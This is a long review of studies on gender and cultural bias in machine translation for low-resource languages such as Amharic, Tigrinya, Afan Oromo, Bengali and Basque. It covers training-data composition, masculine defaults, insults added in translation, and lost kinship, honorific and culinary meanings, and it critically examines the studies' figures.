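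To find out what the text is about, the team used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same sentences. They set the software to find 50 groups in each language's NLLB text and five in each benchmark, and native speakers named each group after reading its most typical words. One Afan Oromo group consisted of English words such as "download" and "tattoo", so the team read about 300 of the Afan Oromo sentences. They found that 53.8% were in Afan Oromo, 40.3% were in another language and 5.9% were mixed. If that sample is typical, NLLB has about 1.7 million sentences in Afan Oromo rather than 3.2 million. The 53.8% share is still far better than the 2% that Kreutzer and colleagues found in CCAligned.

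Religion and politics were the most common themes in NLLB:

| Language | Religious topics (%) | Political topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Afan Oromo | 8 | 22 |
| Amharic | 12 | 8 |
| Tigrinya | 20 | 14 |

These are shares of the 50 topics, not of the sentences, so they only roughly indicate how much of the text is religious. A more direct check compared NLLB with other collections. Of 11,726 sentences in one Amharic Bible collection, 71% also appear in NLLB, compared with under 1% in a news collection of similar size. Web mining has evidently collected much of the scripture that developers were already using.

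The benchmarks, by contrast, are mostly about news, health and sport. A system can therefore score well on them even if it translates political and religious sentences badly, and a wrong word on those subjects can easily offend. The mismatch also hurts people who want to translate a medical leaflet, because the training text contains less about medicine than about religion or politics.

### Counting men and women

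Nigatu and colleagues then extracted people's names with software. Native speakers labelled every name that occurred at least 100 times, and a random sample of 200 rarer ones, as typically male, typically female or neutral. Women's names made up between 7.74% (MAFAND) and 18.98% (NLLB's Afan Oromo text) of the total.

Scripture is probably part of the reason for the shortage of women. The most frequent names in NLLB's Amharic and Tigrinya text are religious, and the Bible names far more men than women. But religious names are rare in the benchmarks, and MAFAND, which has the lowest share of women, consists of news. FLORES's sentences come from English Wikipedia, so its shortage of women predates the Amharic translation and would appear in a translation into any other language. Local writing isn't necessarily more balanced. Nigatu and colleagues cite a study of an Afan Oromo school textbook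 in which over 63% of the nouns, pronouns and verbs referred to males.

Verbs showed a similar imbalance. In Amharic, "temare" means "he learned" and "temarech" means "she learned", so software can identify the subject's gender from the verb. Masculine verbs outnumbered feminine ones in every collection, by up to 72 percentage points. The real gap may be wider, because the software sometimes mistook neutral words for feminine verbs. But a masculine verb does not always refer to a man. Tigrinya uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, and all three languages tend to treat large objects as masculine and small ones as feminine. The team also counted each distinct word only once, however often it occurred. The name counts are therefore better evidence that women are missing from the text.

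### Is the largest collection the most demeaning?

Nigatu and colleagues report that demeaning content about women was most prominent in Amharic, the language with by far the most text, and conclude that quantity does not guarantee quality. In NLLB's Amharic sentences containing words such as "he" or "father", the typical words of one topic included a derogatory term for female sex workers. In MAFAND, one topic included "hot girls", "university campus", "for rich people", "monster" and the name of an ethnic group.

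This shows that a large collection is not automatically a decent one, but it does not show that content gets worse as a collection grows. The team identified the problem from lists of typical words and did not count demeaning sentences, so their share of the text is unknown. Amharic also differs from the other two languages in many ways besides collection size, including which websites publish in it. The "hot girls" topic comes from a benchmark of fewer than 2,000 sentences, so large size cannot explain it.

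### A fill-in-the-blank test

The team also tested whether a model would learn these patterns. They took AfriBERTa, a small language model already trained on all three languages, and trained it further on NLLB's text. Then they gave it sentences with a missing word. To make these, they started with 22 Amharic sentences about people's occupations, added adjectives such as "big" and "beautiful", and blanked out different words, which produced 376 test items. Native speakers translated the items into the other two languages and marked which gender each blank called for.

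The table gives the model's first choices, in per cent, for blanks that called for a feminine word:

| Language | Stage | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral | Nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Before NLLB | 20 | 36 | 25 | 20 |
| Amharic | After NLLB | 18 | 46 | 25 | 11 |
| Afan Oromo | Before NLLB | 13 | 9 | 72 | 5 |
| Afan Oromo | After NLLB | 17 | 14 | 64 | 4 |
| Tigrinya | Before NLLB | 26 | 45 | 14 | 15 |
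| Tigrinya | After NLLB | 55 | 11 | 28 | 6 |

In Amharic, the extra text roughly halved the model's nonsensical answers, but masculine words replaced them, making the model more biased. In Afan Oromo, feminine and masculine answers both became more common, but masculine ones increased slightly more.

The change in Tigrinya was much larger and in the opposite direction. The percentages are based on 76 Amharic blanks and 65 Tigrinya ones, so the model gave eight more masculine answers in Amharic and 22 fewer in Tigrinya. The largest change in the experiment was therefore a reduction in bias, in the language with the smallest collection and the largest share of religious topics. The team does not explain this result. NLLB's Tigrinya text includes a topic on women and gender issues, which may have helped. The starting model also matters. A second model, mBERT, had not previously been trained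 on any of the three languages. After training on the same text, it still filled 38% of these Tigrinya blanks with masculine words and 11% with feminine words.

Some of the stereotypes the test found are part of the language itself. Before the Afan Oromo word for property, AfriBERTa always supplied "abbaa", which means "father" but also "owner". This is a common expression, so more Afan Oromo text, however much is added, is unlikely to stop the model from repeating it. Other associations have less to do with grammar, such as the model's association of engineers with men in Tigrinya.

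A model that fills in blanks is also more easily biased than a model that translates, which has a source sentence to follow. If the English uses "she" and the training pairs are correct, a system can learn to use a feminine Amharic verb even if women are rare in the text. The shortage of women should matter most when the English leaves gender open, as in "the doctor arrived", but the Amharic verb must be masculine or feminine. Nigatu and colleagues did not examine the English side of the pairs, so they could not tell how often the two sides differed in gender. They mention an earlier test that found strong gender bias in the NLLB model's translations. That finding fits their results but does not establish that the imbalance in the text causes the bias.

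## How do systems add stereotypes that the original sentence does not contain?

The Bengali sentence "shey ekjon daktar" means that someone is a doctor. Nothing in the sentence, including the pronoun "shey", shows the doctor's gender, so translating "shey" as "he" or "she" adds a fact that the Bengali doesn't contain. "They" doesn't specify a gender, although some readers will take it as plural. In a 2023 study, ChatGPT translated this sentence on ten different days and wrote "he" every time.

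Bengali does have gendered nouns, such as "shikkhok" for a male teacher and "shikkhika" for a female teacher, though Ghosh and Chatterjee describe a growing movement to use the traditionally male form for everyone. They also argue that systems that default to "he" burden Bengali novelists, who must supply enough clues to convince English readers that a female doctor is not a man. The problem is worse for non-binary characters, because the Bengali pronoun describes them correctly but neither "he" nor "she" does.

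### How a majority becomes a rule

Suppose that 70% of the training sentences about doctors use "he" and 30% use "she", and that the source sentence gives no clue. If the model gives "he" a probability of p, its average penalty during training is

−[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)]

If 70% of the doctors in the training text are male, the training loss is lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 0.7, so a well-trained model learns the proportion correctly. The exaggeration, called amplification, happens when the system chooses a word. If it always picks the most likely one, it writes "he" for every doctor whose gender the source sentence does not specify, and 70% becomes 100%. It would do the same if only 51% of the doctors in the training text were male.

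A system could instead draw words at random according to their probabilities, and then it would write "he" about 70% of the time. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods for German to English. Where the human translator had used "she", the system also wrote "she" 35% of the time with random draws, but only 4% of the time when it searched for the most likely sentence. Both versions had the same BLEU score only because the team had stopped training the model that used search early, so part of the drop may come from poor training.

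Their results for English to German are better evidence, because searching for the most likely sentence made the feminine pronoun more common. German "sie" also means "they" and "you", so it is the more frequent word. The method therefore favours whatever is common, which for English pronouns is usually "he". Developers use it anyway because it improves translation in general. In the same study, a fully trained model scored 14 BLEU points lower with random draws than with this search.

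### ChatGPT in six languages

The test with the Bengali doctor comes from Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, one of the first studies of ChatGPT as a translator. They put 50 common US occupations into the same Bengali sentence, and native speakers helped them write equivalents in five other languages with neutral pronouns. The table gives the number of occupations for which ChatGPT used each English pronoun:

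| Language | "He" | "She" | "He/she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| Persian | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

ChatGPT never used "they". Its choices were also rigid in the repeated Bengali tests, although the pronoun varied from day to day for four occupations. It wrote "he" on all ten days for 29 of the 50 occupations. If it had drawn pronouns at random with a 70% chance of "he", it would have done so for fewer than 3% of them.

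ChatGPT translated doctors and engineers as men and nurses and therapists as women from all six languages, although the languages belong to several families and their speakers live in very different societies. The translations all share English, so ChatGPT probably applied associations from English text to everyone. The evidence is limited because Ghosh and Caliskan tested the other five languages only once.

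They also gave ChatGPT longer Bengali sentences, in which someone wakes up, does something and goes to work as, say, a doctor. If the person cooked breakfast or cleaned the room, ChatGPT wrote "she" for every occupation, including doctor. It did the same if the person read a book. That result is harder to explain as a stereotype, because earlier research had found that translation systems linked reading with men.

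When ChatGPT translated English into Bengali, it gave men more respect than women in the same job, although nothing in the English justified this. Bengali has a more respectful pronoun, "tini", alongside the ordinary "shey". For ten occupations whose Bengali names differ for men and women, ChatGPT chose the right form of the noun each time, but it translated "he" as "tini" and "she" as "shey".

### One man, one woman, one pronoun

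When a system translates a gender-neutral pronoun for a doctor as "he", one could argue that it is reflecting training text in which most doctors are men. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) avoids this problem by mentioning one man and one woman in each example. One Turkish example says that Sally and Adam are rivals, then uses the gender-neutral pronoun "o" to say that one of them runs faster. Google Translate, GPT-4 and two other systems all translated the second sentence as "He runs faster."

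The full test has 3,950 such scenarios, written in or translated into Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. A system with no preference would choose "he" and "she" equally often when the context doesn't settle the matter. The results, in per cent, were:

| What the sentence is about | Google: "he" | Google: "she" | GPT-4: "he" | GPT-4: "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 84 | 14 | 77 | 18 |
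| Professional success | 76 | 18 | 60 | 19 |
| Traits associated with women | 71 | 25 | 53 | 35 |
| Nothing linked to a stereotype | 68 | 29 | 50 | 32 |

Both systems used "he" more often than "she", even in the last row. Mentioning leadership strengthened this tendency, but mentioning traits associated with women did not make it weaker than in the neutral sentences. Most of the bias here is therefore a general tendency to use "he", and a stereotype about leaders adds to it.

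In another group of sentences, the context showed which pronoun was correct, and it was "he" about as often as "she". Google Translate still wrote "he" 85% of the time and was right in only 55% of cases, while GPT-4 was right in 89%. Both systems failed on an Indonesian sentence about an astronaut uncle, a chef aunt, and one of them preparing meals in zero gravity. They attributed the cooking to the aunt, although the zero gravity pointed to the uncle.

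The pronoun counts are more useful than the study's overall accuracy scores. For ambiguous sentences, Zahraei and Emami accepted only translations such as "One is helpful and kind", which few people would write, and this partly explains GPT-4's overall score of 36%. GPT-4 is also an old model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake with the male nurses in the Czech example shows that newer models still misjudge gender.

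### When the English states the gender

Translation from English can require the same kind of guess. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation for Amharic, Tigrinya, and Afaan Oromoo* (Sewunetie, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The nurse helped the doctor." This sentence has eight possible translations into Amharic, because each person can be male or female and the verb can take an ordinary or a respectful form. In January 2024, Google Translate chose a female nurse and a male doctor.

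The main test used 2,400 English sentences that state the person's gender, such as "She is a doctor", so Google Translate did not have to guess it. Half the sentences were about men and half about women. Google Translate translated them into the three Ethiopian languages, and three paid language experts judged by majority whether each translation kept the original gender. Gender bias appeared in 72.5% of the Amharic translations, 81% of the Tigrinya and 93% of the Afan Oromo.

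These rates are too high to be a measure of stereotyping. A system that turned every woman into a man would still be right about the men, so it would fail on only half the sentences. For Afan Oromo to reach 93%, the experts must have marked at least 86% of the sentences about men as biased too. Afan Oromo also marks gender in job titles less than the other two languages do. The experts probably counted other mistakes as bias. They reported faults in the wording of the sentence or the job title in 74% to 82% of translations, depending on the language. Native speakers were unhappy with the translations, but the study doesn't establish how often Google Translate turned a female doctor into a man.

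### Basque jobs and Basque workers

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) is the most detailed study of a low-resource language. Basque has neither gendered pronouns nor grammatical gender, while Spanish and French have both, so a translator from Basque must usually choose a masculine or feminine job title. The study examines whether those choices at least match the jobs men and women do in the Basque Country.

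The team began with WinoMT, an English test whose sentences contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair." GPT-4o translated the sentences into Basque. The team then corrected the translations and changed details such as currencies and emergency numbers. Sentences that differed only in "he" or "she" in English became identical in Basque, and removing the duplicates left 1,827.

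Fifteen systems translated these into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. They included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Google Translate, an NLLB model and Itzuli, the Basque Government's own translator. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the job titles, and the team worked out their gender from the article or the word ending. The team then compared the results with figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service.

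The comparison uses a score called GRAPE, which Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, introduced. For masculine forms it is

GRAPE-M = (share of masculine translations ÷ share of men in the job) − 1

A score of 0 means that the shares match, and a score of 1 means twice as many masculine forms as the labour figures would predict. Women make up 96.5% of Basque housekeepers, which leaves 3.5% for men. The GRAPE-M of 23.4 in Spanish therefore implies that 24.4 × 3.5%, or about 85%, of the translations were masculine. The same calculation works for the other mostly female jobs with high scores:

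| Occupation | Women in the job (%) | GRAPE-M in Spanish | Implied masculine translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5 | 23.4 | 85 |
| Tailor | 92.7 | 12.4 | 98 |
| Receptionist | 89.3 | 7.7 | 93 |
| Cashier | 86.8 | 6.9 | 104 |
| Hairdresser | 86.2 | 5.9 | 95 |

A share of 104% is impossible, so at least one of the published figures for cashiers must be wrong. It is still clear that in all five jobs, most workers are women but the systems' translations refer mostly to men.

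However, GRAPE scores are easy to misread. Housekeepers have by far the highest masculine score despite having the lowest share of masculine translations, because dividing by 3.5% inflates the result. Feminine scores can look too low instead. Murillo and colleagues call the feminine score for nurses, 0.18 in Spanish, very weak. But if 84% of nurses are women, the highest possible score is 0.19, so 0.18 could mean that the systems made nearly every nurse a woman. Some high feminine scores result from translation errors. One system often translated "ertzain", a Basque police officer, as "la Ertzaintza", the name of the police force, which is feminine in Spanish.

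The team also calculated how closely the share of feminine translations for each job rose and fell with the share of women in it. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match in pattern, and 0 would mean no relationship:

| System | Basque to Spanish | Basque to French |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Latxa, 8 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.25 |
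| Latxa, 70 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| NLLB | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Latxa, a version of Meta's Llama adapted to Basque, did better than the unadapted model in all four comparisons. With only 78 occupations, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but their consistency suggests a real effect. Murillo and colleagues think that adaptation made the model more sensitive to local gender patterns. The model may just have learned what the job titles mean, since a model that hasn't learned the Basque word for nurse can't associate it with women.

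A higher correlation is not always an improvement, either. A system that translated everyone as a man would have no correlation, while one that translated every nurse as a woman and every mechanic as a man would have a high correlation, but many people would call that stereotyping.

Systems translated masculine and feminine sentences into Basque about equally well. Researchers wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences about people, then compared the quality of the Basque translations. The differences in chrF++, a translation quality score, were below 0.5 points from Spanish and at most 1.5 from English, where the largest difference favoured the feminine version. Five of the 60 comparisons (two scores, two source languages and 15 systems) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. Basque seldom requires a translator to state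 gender, so systems have fewer chances to get it wrong.

### The masculine default and the occupational stereotype

A system that turns a receptionist into a man isn't following a stereotype about receptionists. It is following a masculine default, the habit of choosing masculine forms when the source does not state gender. An occupational stereotype makes the choice depend on the job. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues separated the two with 9,805 English texts covering 436 occupations, none of which revealed the worker's gender. They grouped the jobs using a set of stereotype ratings from 1975. In French, these were the approximate shares of masculine translations, in per cent, leaving aside the few that avoided gender:

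| System | Jobs seen as male | Jobs seen as neutral | Jobs seen as female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 98 | 98 | 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 93 | 39 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | 90 | 84 | 41 |

The masculine default explains the middle column, where nearly everyone is a man although the jobs have no strong association with either sex. The stereotype explains the drop in the last column. Jobs seen as male are translated as masculine only slightly more often than neutral ones, because neutral jobs are already nearly always masculine. Women therefore appear mainly in a few jobs, such as nurse and midwife.

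The systems amplify stereotypes here too. For 374 of the 436 occupations, they used one gender more than 80% of the time on average, and for 293 they used only one. Changing the text from a news report to a short story or a conversation made little difference.

The systems don't always assign the same jobs to women, though. When translating from English, they usually made housekeeping supervisors women, but when translating from Basque, they made housekeepers men. This may be because the Basque word leads to a different Spanish job title, but Murillo and colleagues don't explain the result. Most systems also made French secretaries men more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of secretaries in France are women.

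Both habits can override a clear statement. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, report how often NLLB gave a job title the right gender in Italian when an English pronoun had already settled it:

| Person in the English sentence | Job associated with men | Job associated with women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 87% | 70% |
| Woman | 24% | 63% |

NLLB's accuracy was 36 percentage points lower for women than for men, averaged over both kinds of job, and 28 points lower when the person did not fit the stereotype, averaged over both sexes. Both gaps apply to a female mechanic. When the researchers swapped "he" and "she" in otherwise identical sentences, NLLB got both versions right in only 30% of pairs, so it often ignored the pronoun. These results are for Italian, which is not a low-resource language, but the same family of models translates many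 languages that are, and it is unlikely to handle gender more accurately in them.

### What should a system write instead?

Researchers disagree about what an unbiased system would do when the source doesn't state a person's gender. Some compare the system's output with an equal split between men and women. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), a study of Google Translate and Hungarian, rejects this and defines the ideal translator as one that reflects the real proportion of men and women in each job. Ghosh and Caliskan expected the system to use "they".

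The choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose that 70 of 100 doctors are men, and a system translates one sentence about each without knowing their gender:

| Rule | Men called "she" | Women called "he" | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 0 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 30 |
| "He" 70% of the time, at random | 21 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 42 |
| "He" half the time, at random | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50 |
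| Always "they" | 0 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0 |

Always writing "he" causes the fewest errors of the three gendered rules, but all of those errors misgender women. Choosing "he" or "she" in proportion to the labour figures causes more errors in total but spreads them across men and women. An equal split treats men and women alike, misgendering half of each group.

Labour statistics also pose a practical problem, because someone has to decide which population's figures to use. The Hungarian study compared translations with both Hungarian and US figures. Ghosh and Caliskan could find no public equivalent of the US figures for Bengal or Bangladesh, and a community of a few thousand speakers is even less likely to have such data. The statistics are still useful for testing the claim that a system merely reflects society. The Basque results refute that claim for housekeepers and receptionists.

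For English, neutral wording is the most defensible standard because it adds nothing to the source. However, readers may take "they" as plural, and if an earlier sentence shows that the doctor is a woman, "they" omits that information. Neutral wording is also much harder in languages that mark gender on articles and nouns. The systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested kept the gender open in fewer than 15% of their French and Greek translations. Spanish and French writers use the masculine when they don't know someone's gender, so a masculine job title in those languages implies less strongly that the person is a man than "he" does in English. Where no neutral wording exists, a system can show several gendered translations and let the user choose.

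### Insults and other stereotypes

Gender stereotypes are the easiest to measure in translation because grammar forces a choice that a program can count. Few languages require a speaker to state someone's caste, ethnicity or religion, so stereotypes about those would appear in the choice of words, which is much harder to count. None of the studies above measured them. Ghosh and Caliskan included both the Muslim and the Hindu way of saying "pray" in Bengali, but they reported only which pronoun the English translation used.

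The best evidence beyond gender concerns insults added in translation. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, used an NLLB model to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences follow patterns such as "I am a disabled parent", with nearly 600 descriptions of people. Software then checked the translations against lists of insults, obscenities and hate speech. It had found no listed words in the English sentences, but it flagged between 0% and 5% of translations, depending on the language. The 5% maximum is partly artificial because the team had dropped languages with higher rates, judging their word lists faulty.

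Four of the six languages with rates above 2% were low-resource: Luo, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka and Tok Pisin. For Basque, a native speaker checked all 4,802 flagged translations and confirmed 4,757, about 1% of all Basque translations of sentences in which people describe themselves. Basque had no confirmed cases in ordinary test sentences.

Some of these insults reflect prejudice, or at least a harsher tone than the original. For example, the model often translated "queer" into Spanish as "marica", a slur. Others look accidental, as when "a gangly child" became "un nen malparit" (roughly "a bastard child") in Catalan. Made-up words such as "blicket" led to insults in 3% of translations, twice the rate for words about sexual orientation. In Luo and Yoruba, the flagged word was usually the translation of "worst", in sentences such as "I think disabled parents are the worst", so the high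 rates in those two languages are weak evidence of how the model treats particular groups.

Poor training pairs are probably a major cause. The team trained small new models after removing sentence pairs in which one side had more words from the lists than the other. The number of flagged translations fell from 1,167 to 129 in Basque and from 3,697 to 70 in Kinyarwanda, with little change in overall quality. This is consistent with the many mismatched pairs found in web text.

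The study says little about ethnicity. "Black" often led to flagged words, and the team suggests that racist associations with colour may be why. The team also mentions "foreign-born" as a possible sign of xenophobia, but "US-born" and "American-born" caused the same problem, so the word "born" may be the cause. The study gives no rates for individual ethnic groups, and a list of insults can't detect a politely worded stereotype. It also left out Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and most other major Indian languages, where caste stereotypes would matter most, because the software could not separate their words reliably.

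Bengali pronouns offer one way to test whether a system adds stereotypes. A researcher could translate the same English sentence into Bengali many times, changing only the person's surname to one typical of a different caste or religion, and count how often the system uses the respectful "tini" rather than "shey" for each group.

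## Which cultural meanings get lost or changed in translation?

Gender is only one of the details that some languages require and others leave open. A Javanese speaker who mentions a sister normally makes clear whether she is older or younger, and a Hindi speaker who mentions a grandmother has to indicate whether she is the mother's or father's mother. Other words are hard to translate because they name something that readers of the other language don't know, such as a local dish, tool or ceremony. Translators call these words culture-specific items.

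Machine translation systems may translate a culturally specific term word by word, replace it with the nearest equivalent common in a dominant culture, or leave it out. A translation can also pass through a third language, usually English or Spanish, and lose a distinction that both the source and target languages make.

### Kinship terms

Google Translate turned "my sister is ten years older than me" into a Javanese sentence that means "my younger sibling is ten years older than me". *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) explains that Javanese has no general word for a sister. It has "mbakyu" for an elder sister and "adhi" for a younger sibling of either sex. The system used "adhi", even though "ten years older than me" showed that the sister was the elder.

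The same thing happened when Google Translate translated "his cousin gave birth to a twin" into Arabic, which has a separate word for each kind of cousin. It used the word for the son of a father's brother, which made the cousin male.

Newer models still choose the wrong word for a relative. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, had five open models write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The English prompts described each relative exactly, for example as "father's elder brother". The share of messages with an accepted term ranged from 24% for Llama 3.3 to 72% for GLM-5.1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B addressed a mother's mother as "dadiji", the word for a father's mother. Hindi and Korean have plenty of text, and writing a message differs slightly from translating one, but both tasks require the same choice of word.

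In Hindi, the models scored an average of 43 percentage points higher on relatives on the father's side than on the matching relatives on the mother's side. Tamil mostly uses one word for both sides and still showed a gap of 9 points, so a gap of that size may be noise. The average Hindi gap is too large to be explained that way, but it ranges from 3 points for GLM-5.1 to 90 for GPT-OSS-120B.

When the models failed to write the right term, they could often still recognise it. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right term from four options 91% of the time but wrote it in only 36% of its messages. The wrong options were fairly easy to rule out, so the 91% probably overstates the model's knowledge. Still, *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in translation, where models recognised cultural knowledge more reliably than they used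 it.

### Forms of respect

Amharic and Tigrinya are related languages, and both have respectful verb forms. As Nigatu and colleagues explain, the Tigrinya forms show gender and the Amharic form does not. For the verb "came", the forms are:

| Meaning | Amharic | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|
| He came (ordinary) | meta | metsi'u |
| She came (ordinary) | metach | metsi'a |
| He came (respectful) | metu | metsi'om |
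| She came (respectful) | metu | metsi'en |
| They came | metu | metsi'om, or metsi'en if all are women |

Translating through English can remove a mark of respect that both the source and target languages have. For example, a Tigrinya sentence about someone's grandmother might use the respectful verb form "metsi'en". A direct translation into Amharic would be "metu", which keeps the respect and drops the gender, as is normal in Amharic. But a developer who has little Amharic–Tigrinya text may translate through English instead. The verb then becomes "she came" in English and "metach" in Amharic, the form used for a friend or a child.

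In the other direction, from Amharic to Tigrinya, even direct translation is difficult because Amharic "metu" doesn't show whether the person is a man or a woman. The system must infer the gender from context or guess. If it translates through English and produces "they came", the Tigrinya will probably be "metsi'om". That happens to be the correct respectful form for a grandfather, but if the sentence is about a grandmother, it wrongly refers to a man or a group of people.

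Translating through an intermediate language can also affect training text. For example, a grammatical note in the Guarani Mbya dictionary apparently became a "prayer" when it was translated into English through Portuguese.

Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, measured how much respect survives translation from English into Hindi and Bengali. They gave six models descriptions of people and other beings, such as gods and animals. The models wrote a paragraph about each one, either directly in the target language or in English first. They then translated the English paragraphs. When the paragraphs named their subject, GPT-4o used respectful forms in 56% of its Hindi translations. On Hindi Wikipedia, the share for comparable subjects is about 78%. (The paper also gives this figure as 86.6%, apparently by swapping Hindi with Bengali, because its own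 breakdown by gender fits only the lower number.)

Wikipedia is a doubtful standard of politeness, though. Hindi articles used respectful forms for about 82% of male subjects and 68% of female ones, so a system that matched them perfectly would use respectful forms less often for women. The native speakers the team consulted also disagreed about which form to use for some people. GPT-4o labelled the forms in its own output and agreed with human labels on 93% of a Hindi sample, so its labelling errors are too few to explain a gap of 22 points.

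### Proverbs and idioms

In Moroccan Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco, someone who is evasive has "dough in his belly". Translated word by word, the phrase suggests that he has eaten too much. R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, tested 19 systems on 423 such expressions and on 1,801 sentences, most of them built around the same expressions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored how well each English translation conveyed the intended meaning, from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (perfect). Its scores correlated strongly (0.82) with the average ratings of three native speakers on a sample of 380. The table gives average scores, with and without six worked examples in the prompt:

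| System | Expression alone | In a sentence | Alone, with examples | In a sentence, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 3.3 billion parameters | 1.5 | 1.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Atlas-Chat, 9 billion parameters | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

NLLB's score of 2 means its translations were "mostly incorrect". Their English still scored about 3 out of 5 for fluency, so a reader who didn't know Darija might not notice the errors.

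The six examples used other expressions, so the Claude models and GPT-4.1 can't have learned the meanings of the tested expressions from them. The models must already have learned many of those meanings but translated too literally until the examples showed what kind of translation was wanted. Some of the gain may just reflect tidier output, because Claude Sonnet's fluency score also rose, from 3.3 to 4.9.

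Real conversations are probably harder than this test. The researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini for some of the expressions, which favours idioms that language models can already produce. Gemini also wrote many of the sentences after being given the intended meaning, so they may contain more clues than a speaker would give. However, the tested models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

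Other languages share this difficulty with Darija. In *Be My Cheese?* (2026), five native speakers of each of 15 languages rated translations by seven models, and figurative language caused persistent failures across models and languages. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) reports that ordinary tests seldom reveal such errors and introduces a benchmark for them, CulT-Eval.

### Foods and tools

*ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,060 recipes collected from nearly 400 villagers, most of them women, in ten languages of eastern India. Native speakers translated three recipes per language into English, and the team compared these translations with those of six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated one cook's curry of star fruit and fish as a curry of bamboo shoot and fish. In a list of utensils, it left out the mortar and pestle and the vegetable basket, and added a cutting board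 and a gas stove.

When Joshi and colleagues gave Gemini background on the language and some sample translations, it restored the star fruit and the mortar but kept the chopping board, which they note Indigenous kitchens almost never have. They blame a bias towards Western cooking. That explains the chopping board well enough, but it fits the bamboo shoot and the gas stove less well, since bamboo shoot is a common food in north-east India and many Indian city kitchens have a gas stove. The model may instead favour whatever appears most often in text about cooking, including the cooking of neighbouring Indian communities.

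Models repeatedly translated "jhingi", which probably means ridge gourd, a vegetable, as prawns or shrimp. A larger neighbouring language may also explain this error, since Hindi has a similar word, "jhinga", which means prawn. In Bodo recipes, silkworms became mushrooms or ordinary meat. For Bodo and Kaman Mishmi, models often wrote good English but invented a different dish.

The study shows that such substitutions happen, but 30 recipes are too few to reliably estimate how often. Two AI judges also gave most of the scores, and people checked a sample.

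*PerCul* (2025) gives a rough count for Persian, a much better-resourced language. A model answered questions about stories set in Iranian culture, first in Persian and then in GPT-4o's English translation. Of the questions it answered correctly in Persian but incorrectly in English, about 27% contained a translation error because Western culture had no equivalent, as when different Persian words all became "sugar bowl". Another 19% were translated correctly but lost cultural detail. The other 54% were translated accurately, so the model's reasoning about the English text caused more of the errors than the translation did. A smaller number of questions became easier in English because the translation added helpful context.

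### Religious terms and names

The Guarani Mbya translation model trained partly on the Bible turned an ordinary story about a rock cliff into one with a tomb. That error came from contamination, but scripture can also distort how a model translates religious words even when it has learned its training pairs correctly. Bible translators need local words for "God", "spirit" and "prayer". If they use the name of a local deity for the Christian God, the model learns that the name means "God" and will translate it that way in traditional stories too. More scripture of the same kind will reinforce the error.

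Names are difficult to translate because many have a meaning, but they should usually be copied unchanged. Nigatu and colleagues note that in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afan Oromo, men's names may suggest power and women's names beauty or delicacy. A system that translates such a name word by word replaces it with an ordinary word for the quality. Copying the name avoids this error, but English readers then miss the meaning that an Amharic speaker would hear. A model might also replace one name with another if it has learned from mismatched pairs, such as the one that names two different prime ministers.

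### Human translators lose meaning too

Many of these meanings are hard for human translators to preserve as well. Khalilia and colleagues say this about kinship terms, and *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) makes the same point about languages such as Mongolian, which has no plain word for "brother". A human who translates a Hindi novel will usually write "uncle" for a father's elder brother, because "my father's elder brother" sounds unnatural when a child is speaking to him. Even the human translation of the recipe has a "wok", a Chinese pan, where the cook probably used a karahi, an Indian one.

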